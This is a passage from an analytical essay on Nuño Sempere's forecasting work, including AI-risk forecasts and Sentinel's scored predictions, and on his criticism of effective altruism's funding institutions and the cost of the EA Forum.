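Many of the most important questions resolve too late to be useful. Nobody could collect on a correct bet that AI will kill everyone, and a correct bet on unimaginable wealth would pay out when money is worth least. An alarming forecast may also lead people to remove the danger, which makes the forecast look wrong. Forecasters can use short-term proxies, or predict what another group will predict in a year, but both are less direct ways to forecast the outcome that matters. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance of a major AI-driven harm by 2050. If one happens, experts saw a one-in-four chance that it would come by 2031. Forecasters also thought a global AI catastrophe was about five times as likely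 if capabilities advance quickly as if they advance slowly. People will be able to score the forecasts of lesser harms, but the catastrophe estimates remain hard to check.

Lack of data is probably the problem that has eased most. Sempere wanted regular data series on chip prices, model sizes, benchmark scores and funding, and forecasting questions, written years ahead, about their future values. He credited the research group Epoch with good early work on this. Todd could grade so many forecasts partly because Epoch now tracks AI companies' revenue and the evaluator METR measures the length of the tasks that models can complete.

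Most forecasters are hobbyists. Sites pay them badly or not at all, so they spend little time on each question and often leave when their careers improve. AI can now do some of this work, which eases the shortage of labour. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the best models approach superforecasters' accuracy, and the institute has built a dashboard where these models forecast catastrophic risks without human help. But if superforecasters are slow to see AI progress coming, models with similar accuracy may be too.

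Despite these problems, Sempere judged that forecasting "does OK" compared with books, think-tank reports and trusting prominent intellectuals. He suggested that a rich funder could weight people's long-term forecasts by their short-term accuracy, which he called a "Faustian bargain" because short-term and long-term forecasting may require different skills. The funder could also write down explicit hypotheses and update them as evidence arrives, hoping to anticipate some events six months to two years earlier. His most ambitious suggestion was to pay people to develop a kind of forecasting that can deal with these problems.

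### The grain of truth problem

Sempere's most general doubt is about Bayesian reasoning. A Bayesian gives each hypothesis a probability and shifts belief towards those that predict the evidence well. If the true hypothesis isn't among those considered, no amount of evidence will lead the Bayesian to it. Sempere suspected that AI was such a case. He pointed out that observers in general had failed to predict the rise of large language models, as had the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that has long warned of AI catastrophe. His remedy is "just-in-time Bayesianism", adding a new hypothesis when it turns up and recalculating as if it had always been there. In *Forecasting*, an index of his own work, he remarks that these considerations "turn out to be important".

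He returned to the subject in his December 2024 memo on the "grain of truth problem". The term comes from game theory, where a reasoner's starting beliefs must give the truth at least some weight. Sempere listed frameworks for thinking about AI that, in his view, had each missed something crucial.

| Framework | What it missed, according to Sempere |
|---|---|
| Alvin Toffler, *Future Shock* (1970) | People adapt better than expected |
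| Ray Kurzweil, *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) | Progress has been continuous, with no nanotechnology |
| Nick Bostrom, *Superintelligence* (2014), and MIRI in the 2010s | AI isn't a single-minded, fanatical agent |
| Robin Hanson, *The Age of Em* (2016) | AI didn't first arrive as digital copies of people |
| Eric Drexler, *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) | Language models are generalists, not many specialists trading with each other |

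Some of these verdicts were premature. Kurzweil expected the singularity in 2045, so its absence in 2024 proves little. Sempere wrote of Bostrom's picture that AI was so far "much more of a tool (Google maps) than an agent (James Bond)". That was reasonable in December 2024. By late 2026, models commonly work as agents, alone or in teams, and often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Part of the objection to Bostrom survives, because agents don't have to be fanatical. But anyone who had based a forecast on the view of AI as a tool would have made the mistake the memo describes.

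Sempere didn't conclude that people should give up on probabilities. In 2023 he had warned that scenario planning could be worse, because its users may assume even more firmly that they know the shape of events and have no way to notice that all their hypotheses are bad. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario published in 2025, is a good test because it contains many checkable predictions. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measured progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace, which they later revised to about 75%. This shows that careful authors can find errors in their own scenario, but measuring the pace of events assumes that the scenario predicted the right events. Lifland and Kokotajlo also judged most of their qualitative predictions to be on pace, which is better evidence that the scenario describes the right events, but they were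 assessing their own work.

Sempere's public position on AI risk fits these doubts. In 2023 he described Samotsvety as "relatively bullish" on AI transforming technology, while the forecasters in a Forecasting Research Institute survey on existential risk were more sceptical. But he distrusts confident stories about how AI will turn out, and complained that some views can't be proved wrong until AI turns on humanity, and that the people who hold them aren't sure enough about the near term to bet on it. He noted that MIRI's published conversations of late 2021 hadn't led to a string of $100,000 bets.

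### Sentinel in practice

Sentinel's weekly reports follow several of Sempere's suggestions. The team reviews news about wars, disease, AI and the economy, and includes probabilities in its written account. A coloured circle shows the alert level. In September 2025, the team raised the level to yellow, which tells a reserve team to pay more attention, because of Russian flights into NATO airspace, official pressure on a US television network and an AI-generated virus. The level was green again in Sentinel's *NATO may shoot down Russian jets next time, US gov may shutdown* (2025), from the end of that month.

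Sentinel's *Houthi PM and cabinet killed, RFK Jr. fires CDC director* (about 1 September 2025) gave a 43% chance that Yemen's Houthi movement would sink a ship in the Red Sea or the Gulf of Aden by the end of the month. Individual estimates ranged from 30% to 62%. The historical rate was 18% (four sinkings in 22 months), but the forecasters went higher because Israel had just killed the Houthi prime minister and the group had vowed to retaliate. On 29 September the Houthis set fire to a Dutch cargo ship, the *Minervagracht*, in an attack, but it stayed afloat. The same report gave a 42% chance that the US Supreme Court would uphold at least three quarters of Trump's tariffs, by value, by the end of May 2026. In February 2026 the Court ruled that the emergency law behind most of them did not authorise tariffs.

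Neither event happened, so each forecast got a Brier score of 0.18. That is better than the 0.25 a forecast of 50% would have scored, but using the historical rate would have scored 0.03 on the ships. Two outcomes can't show much about the team's accuracy. Even if both probabilities were exactly right, there would be about a one-in-three chance that neither event would happen. Sentinel had also given a 68% chance that a copyright lawsuit against Anthropic would go to trial. After Anthropic settled, Sentinel admitted in the report that it had "missed this somewhat".

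Other questions suffer from vague definitions. The report gave a 44% chance that an AI-assisted cyberattack would do at least $1 billion of damage in the US in the last quarter of 2025, but noted that even the number of past attacks on that scale depended on judgement calls.

Sempere (2026) publishes Sentinel's feed, but the probabilities come from several forecasters. In *‘I was seriously wrong’*, carried by Nextgov/FCW and Defense One, Croxton (2026) reported in November that Sentinel had moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028. That is the group's forecast, and Sempere's own may differ.

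Other skilled forecasters expect a much longer wait. In the spring of 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster 2047. That may be a harder milestone than Sentinel's, and the panel answered about half a year earlier, but neither difference obviously explains a gap of about twenty years. One advantage of Sentinel's date is that people can check it soon.

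## Criticism of effective altruism's institutions

Sempere's estimates and forecasts could help effective altruism only if funders acted on them. After leaving QURI in 2023, he wrote several posts criticizing the movement's main institutions. The best known, *Unflattering aspects of Effective Altruism* (March 2024), advises members to rely less on those institutions.

### The ideal of being formidable

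Sempere's criticism rests on a demanding standard. In *Why are we not harder, better, faster, stronger?*, Sempere (2023) asked why he and the people around him achieve less than they could, and described the quality they lack as being "formidable". He suspected that ordinary careers produce harmless people, and that groups trade ability and honesty for niceness, comfort and job security. He called his answers impressionistic and incomplete. He left out EA's leaders because he couldn't see how to discuss them tactfully, but wrote about them the following March.

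Sempere listed eight constraints that held Open Philanthropy back, including US law, respectable opinion on the American left, loyalty to staff and past grantees, slowness to trust people, and a wish to seem nice. He wrote that an actor with no constraints is "infinitely more powerful" than one with many. He thought these constraints might explain why the foundation had funded Hypermind, a forecasting platform he found clumsy, when it could have invested early in Manifold, a prediction market site. He estimated Hypermind's value at 0.1% to 2% of Manifold's, without showing a calculation.

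The word "infinitely" leaves out the benefits of constraints. Employees and grantees can plan around a foundation that keeps its promises, which is why Open Philanthropy left criminal justice slowly. As an example of something the law rules out, Sempere cites a man who developed his own COVID vaccine and gave it to an estimated 20,000 people. A foundation that worked that way would need to be right very often, because each failure would make people less willing to work with it.

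Sempere's ideal also includes freedom for subordinates. In November 2023, he wrote about *Auftragstaktik*, a Prussian military method in which a commander sets a clear objective and provides the means, and subordinates decide how to reach it. He said he preferred to command and be commanded this way, and added that independence works better with a system of incentives and control. The FTX Future Fund had tried something similar by letting outside experts make grants on their own judgement. It ended because its money came from FTX, so its collapse is little evidence about whether delegation works. Sempere also had a stake in the idea, since he disclosed in September 2023 that Manifund, a newer project to decentralise EA funding, had given him $50,000 to grant to others.

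### The argument for walking away

Sempere began *Unflattering aspects* by separating EA's philosophy from the movement. He wrote that someone could want to reform finance after the 2008 crisis and still find Occupy Wall Street disappointing. Similarly, people can agree that charity should be effective without wanting to join the organisations built around that idea.

His next premise is that the movement is organised around one billionaire's money. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gives away his fortune through Open Philanthropy. Organisations compete for its grants, and members compete for jobs at those organisations. Sempere estimated that the foundation directed about 90% of EA's funding. He based this on 2021, when it gave $450 million and, he guessed, all other sources gave no more than $45 million, including the $23 million from Jaan Tallinn, the other billionaire he named.

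That guess implies a share of 91%. If the others had given $150 million, the share would still have been 75%, so the foundation would have dominated either way. But its dominance depends on what counts as EA funding. Including everyone who gives to a bednet charity, for example, would lower the share.

Sempere thought this concentration would matter less if funders could measure value reliably, because any project above a known standard would get money. He thought global health came close to this, because Charity Entrepreneurship could look for new charities that would score well with GiveWell. Animal welfare is messier, though he thought estimates were possible. In AI safety, nobody has a good way to show that one research programme is better than another, so funding depends on the judgement of a small, busy group. Applicants therefore compete for that group's attention, and some visit or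 move to the San Francisco Bay Area to get it.

He thought giving grantmakers more time wouldn't solve this, because demand for free money would still exceed supply, and charismatic applicants who knew the grantmakers would still beat awkward ones who did good work. In a footnote, he suggested keeping grantmakers anonymous and letting the public bet $20,000 on whether a particular person was one, which he thought would keep their identities secret.

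Sempere's premise that personal access can decide a grant rests on what he had seen, since he had no figures on how often this happens. It also suggests that his earlier estimation methods had not worked well enough for AI safety, because access to grantmakers would matter much less if they had.

His complaints about leadership mostly concern his own experience. He had disagreed with Open Philanthropy about forecasting grants, worldview diversification, and the commitment to give away all of Moskovitz's money within his lifetime, and he hadn't felt "particularly heard". He didn't know whether a critic was supposed to write a Forum post or corner someone at a party. He also noted that Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's former head, had long left comments on his own posts unanswered. The foundation did sometimes respond to criticism. It had answered the criminal justice review in public, and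 one of its grantmakers emailed to correct what *Unflattering aspects* had suggested about how he joined Anthropic's board. But Sempere lacked evidence that criticism changed the foundation's decisions.

To support his claim that Open Philanthropy had become a slow bureaucracy, Sempere cited the extra $100 million that he said it had spent while leaving criminal justice, and $8.5 million for Metaculus. He would have preferred many small experiments, like Scott Alexander's grants, one of which he had received. The figures show what Open Philanthropy spent, but not that small grants would have achieved more.

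Sempere also accused leaders of a double standard. They warned members about the "unilateralist's curse", the problem that when many people can each take a risky step alone, the most optimistic person is likely to act even if most of the others are right to hold back. Yet Open Philanthropy had made large bets of its own, including $30 million for OpenAI.

One reader replied that the curse didn't apply to that grant. If 1,000 thoughtful people each have a button that would wipe out mosquitoes and nobody has pressed it, their restraint suggests that pressing it would be a mistake. Someone with the only button has no such evidence, and Moskovitz was nearly in that position because he was close to being the only billionaire with an EA outlook. This answers the narrow charge, but a funder who can act alone on something so important has all the more reason to invite criticism first. Sempere's broader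 complaint was that the foundation didn't do this enough.

Sempere would have followed EA's leaders anyway if they had shown "white-hot competence", but he didn't think they had. He spent two sentences on this premise and offered no new evidence for it.

Sempere concluded that members should "walk away more often". They could still take EA money sometimes, but should make sure they could comfortably leave, and the more entrepreneurial might do better to earn a fortune and give it away themselves. He compared EA's members to the Cid, the hero of a medieval Spanish poem, who would have been a fine knight if he'd had a good lord. The advice makes sense even for readers who reject his view of the leaders, because depending on one funder is risky when nobody can measure the work reliably. People who can earn money elsewhere, as Sempere can, will find it easier to follow.

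### The funder's share since then

In November 2025, Open Philanthropy became Coefficient Giving, a name meant to reflect its growing number of donors. According to its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Coefficient Giving directed a record amount in 2025, over $1 billion. More than $200 million of that came from donors other than Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and his wife give, and that amount had more than doubled in a year.

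Nobody seems to have published a total for the whole movement, so it isn't clear whether Coefficient still directs 90% of the funding, the figure Sempere gave. For that to be true, all other EA funders together would have had to give only about $110 million. This comparison is rough, because Coefficient also funds causes such as housing reform that many people wouldn't count as EA. The couple supplied about four fifths of Coefficient's money, so they can no longer be the source of 90% of any total that includes all of Coefficient's grants.

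Other funding sources are growing from a low base. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Building sustainable momentum* (2026) describes "overdependence on a single funder" as a risk, and reports that CEA's Animal Welfare Fund raised $9.9 million in 2025, nearly as much as in the previous three years combined. The 2025 total is about 1% of what Coefficient directed. According to *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026), Coefficient is still the largest single funder of "meta" charities, which help indirectly, for example by raising money for other charities. Its budget for work on careers and effective giving roughly tripled in 2026.

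Coefficient also seems faster than the foundation Sempere described. After changing its approval process to move faster, it spent $157 million on technical AI safety in 2025, spread over more than 200 grants. The year before, it had spent $46 million. In the letter, its chief executive also warned against treating grantees almost like subcontractors, which is close to Sempere's ideal of delegation. But faster grants aren't evidence that applicants without connections now get a fair hearing.

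### Replies on the EA Forum

JWS, the Forum user who had objected to Sempere's examples of moderation, also rejected the way he framed EA. JWS saw EA mainly as a set of ideas, and argued that if Moskovitz closed his foundation, the case for helping the very poor would be just as strong and factory farming would be just as bad. JWS found phrases such as "pledge allegiance to the EA machine" hostile and suggested that a title about how EA is structured would have been fairer, but agreed that leaders should be more accountable to the community.

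Sempere replied that treating EA as a set of beliefs makes it harder to notice what happens to people in it. He said they arrive with the ideas, then find themselves working to get funding from Open Philanthropy or a job at one of a few organisations. JWS agreed that this "switcheroo" was a problem but wouldn't call it EA, so by then they disagreed mostly about what the term "EA" should cover.

One former CEA employee, who managed its grants to local groups from 2018 to 2021, later described a way the switch can happen. The employee had judged the grants mainly by whether group members went on to jobs that might do a lot of good. In 2026 the employee called this a mistake, saying it gave organisers a strong incentive to push people towards careers that CEA would recognise.

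The argument about tone is harder to settle. In July 2023, Sempere had complained that institutions can dismiss criticism by objecting to its form, and that meeting their standards takes so much effort that people produce too little criticism. He favoured Crocker's rules, under which people announce that they will accept blunt or flawed criticism, though he admitted that malicious critics could exploit them. But the harsh wording of his post also obscured its point for JWS, who first took it to mean that Open Philanthropy's staff were knowingly deceiving members to keep control of them. JWS later accepted that Sempere probably meant something milder, that the foundation's words and actions didn't match. Sempere softened one phrase that had bothered JWS.

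JWS's remaining worry was that Sempere seemed to want more maximising, when many people blamed FTX's collapse on reckless maximising. JWS quoted lines in which Sempere had suggested that an ambitious movement might produce a few people like Sam Bankman-Fried, FTX's founder. Sempere called it hostile to take quotations out of context. One quotation came from a post imagining alternative versions of EA, and in the other he had said that he wasn't sure he agreed with the idea, though he thought there was "something to it". He wrote that his actual view was that "quantification is underdeployed on the margin" and can reveal Pareto improvements. He also thought EA should be more ambitious, but this didn't commit him to thinking that more maximising is always good.

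Another reader, Arepo, defended Sempere, saying it was unfair to accuse him of confusing the movement with the philosophy when the post has a section separating them. In Arepo's reading, Sempere thought the rest of EA had great potential but was held back by relying too much on Open Philanthropy, and the charge of hypocrisy was about the foundation's own risk-taking, not a call for everyone to take more risks.

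That is a fair reading of the March 2024 post. The July 2023 post supports JWS's worry more, because in it Sempere listed obeying the law among the constraints that weaken a foundation. Adding more estimates doesn't require removing that constraint, and he would have lost little by leaving it off the list.

### What the Forum cost

In October 2023, Sempere criticised CEA's management of the EA Forum, partly to have a small, concrete case to cite in a larger piece. This is the easiest part of his criticism to test because it includes a budget and a prediction.

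Sempere wrote that the Forum cost about $2 million a year and had employed eight people that July. Screenshots from 2018 to 2023 show the front page filling up with sidebars, pinned posts and symbols. He contrasted this with Hacker News, a technology forum with five million monthly users, a plain design and three moderators. He advised CEA to cut the staff back to about one developer and one person for content, which would save over $1 million a year. He predicted it would probably have to do so anyway, because donors wouldn't keep paying.

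Sempere hadn't modelled the Forum's value in depth, but he sketched an argument for the $1.5 million of annual spending he doubted. If the Forum had 500,000 visitors a year and improvements kept 1% of them involved in EA, that would add 5,000 people, worth $50 million at $10,000 each. He had no data on the percentage, but he didn't believe the 1%, since effects that people guess at 1% are often 0.01%. At 0.01%, the gain would be $500,000, well below the spending.

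The comparison with Hacker News shows that a large forum can be cheap to run, but the EA Forum does more than host discussion. Cheng (2024), in *Sarah Cheng's Quick takes*, called its directories of people and local groups "essential infrastructure". She also defended the busier front page, where a section for short, unpolished posts had encouraged discussion. LessWrong had copied the section, and one of its developers agreed that it had worked well there.

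Cheng also corrected Sempere's budget figure. The $2 million was the highest annual budget for the whole CEA Online Team, when it had at least eight people, and that period had ended by July 2023. By October 2024 the team had six people and a budget of about $1.6 million. Roughly $960,000 of that was for staff, who spent about a tenth of their time on other projects, leaving around $860,000 of staff time for the Forum. Sempere's figure was already out of date when he published it, and he used it again in March 2024.

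Cheng and Sempere agreed that the question was what the last dollar achieved. Her team had estimated the value of one more software engineer, and the whole 90% range was above break-even. The model, written in Squiggle, had more than 100 factors. CEA hadn't published it, and Cheng said that colleagues didn't fully agree about it. As an example of what engineering can add, she said that computer-narrated audio brought in about eight hours of use a day, or 14,600 hours over five years, while her most popular post had received about 23 hours in total.

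CEA then cut the Forum's staff anyway. In *Three lower-cost options for running the EA Forum*, the Online Team outlined cheaper arrangements and said the exercise hadn't changed its strategy. But Cheng (2026) reported in *Moving on from the EA Forum* that staffing had fallen from the equivalent of about five full-time employees to about two during 2025, and to a little over one and a half in 2026.

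Sempere was right about the size of the Forum team, though the change took about two years, but he was wrong about the reason. CEA as a whole grew from 42 to 66 staff in 2025, partly by absorbing other teams, and spent $21.8 million. It moved people off the Forum mainly to expand its other programmes.

The cuts also tested whether the larger team had been necessary. In the March 2024 discussion, one defender of the budget had argued that a bare-bones Forum would get about a fifth of the use, as the old EA Forum had, or die, as the first version of LessWrong had. *CEA is growing again* (Li, McCurdy and colleagues, 2026) reports that 11,419 people logged in during 2025, compared with 11,318 the year before. The number who read at least 20 posts and also wrote something barely changed, from 1,809 to 1,798. Use had fallen throughout the previous two years, when the team was larger.

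This is good evidence for Sempere's view that the extra staff added little, at least in the short run. It doesn't show that CEA could have managed without them from the start, because the smaller team inherited software that the larger one had built. These numbers also don't measure the quality of discussion, and Cheng wrote that drama attracts the most engagement and produces the worst comment sections.

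She had also been surprised by how little technical work affected use, even when the changes had seemed sure to work. Sempere had made a similar argument about the Forum's new features, but she concluded that more effort should go into finding strong writers and that moderators should be able to reject weak posts, because she no longer trusted the community to correct itself. Sempere had wanted a small team that would guide discussion only lightly.
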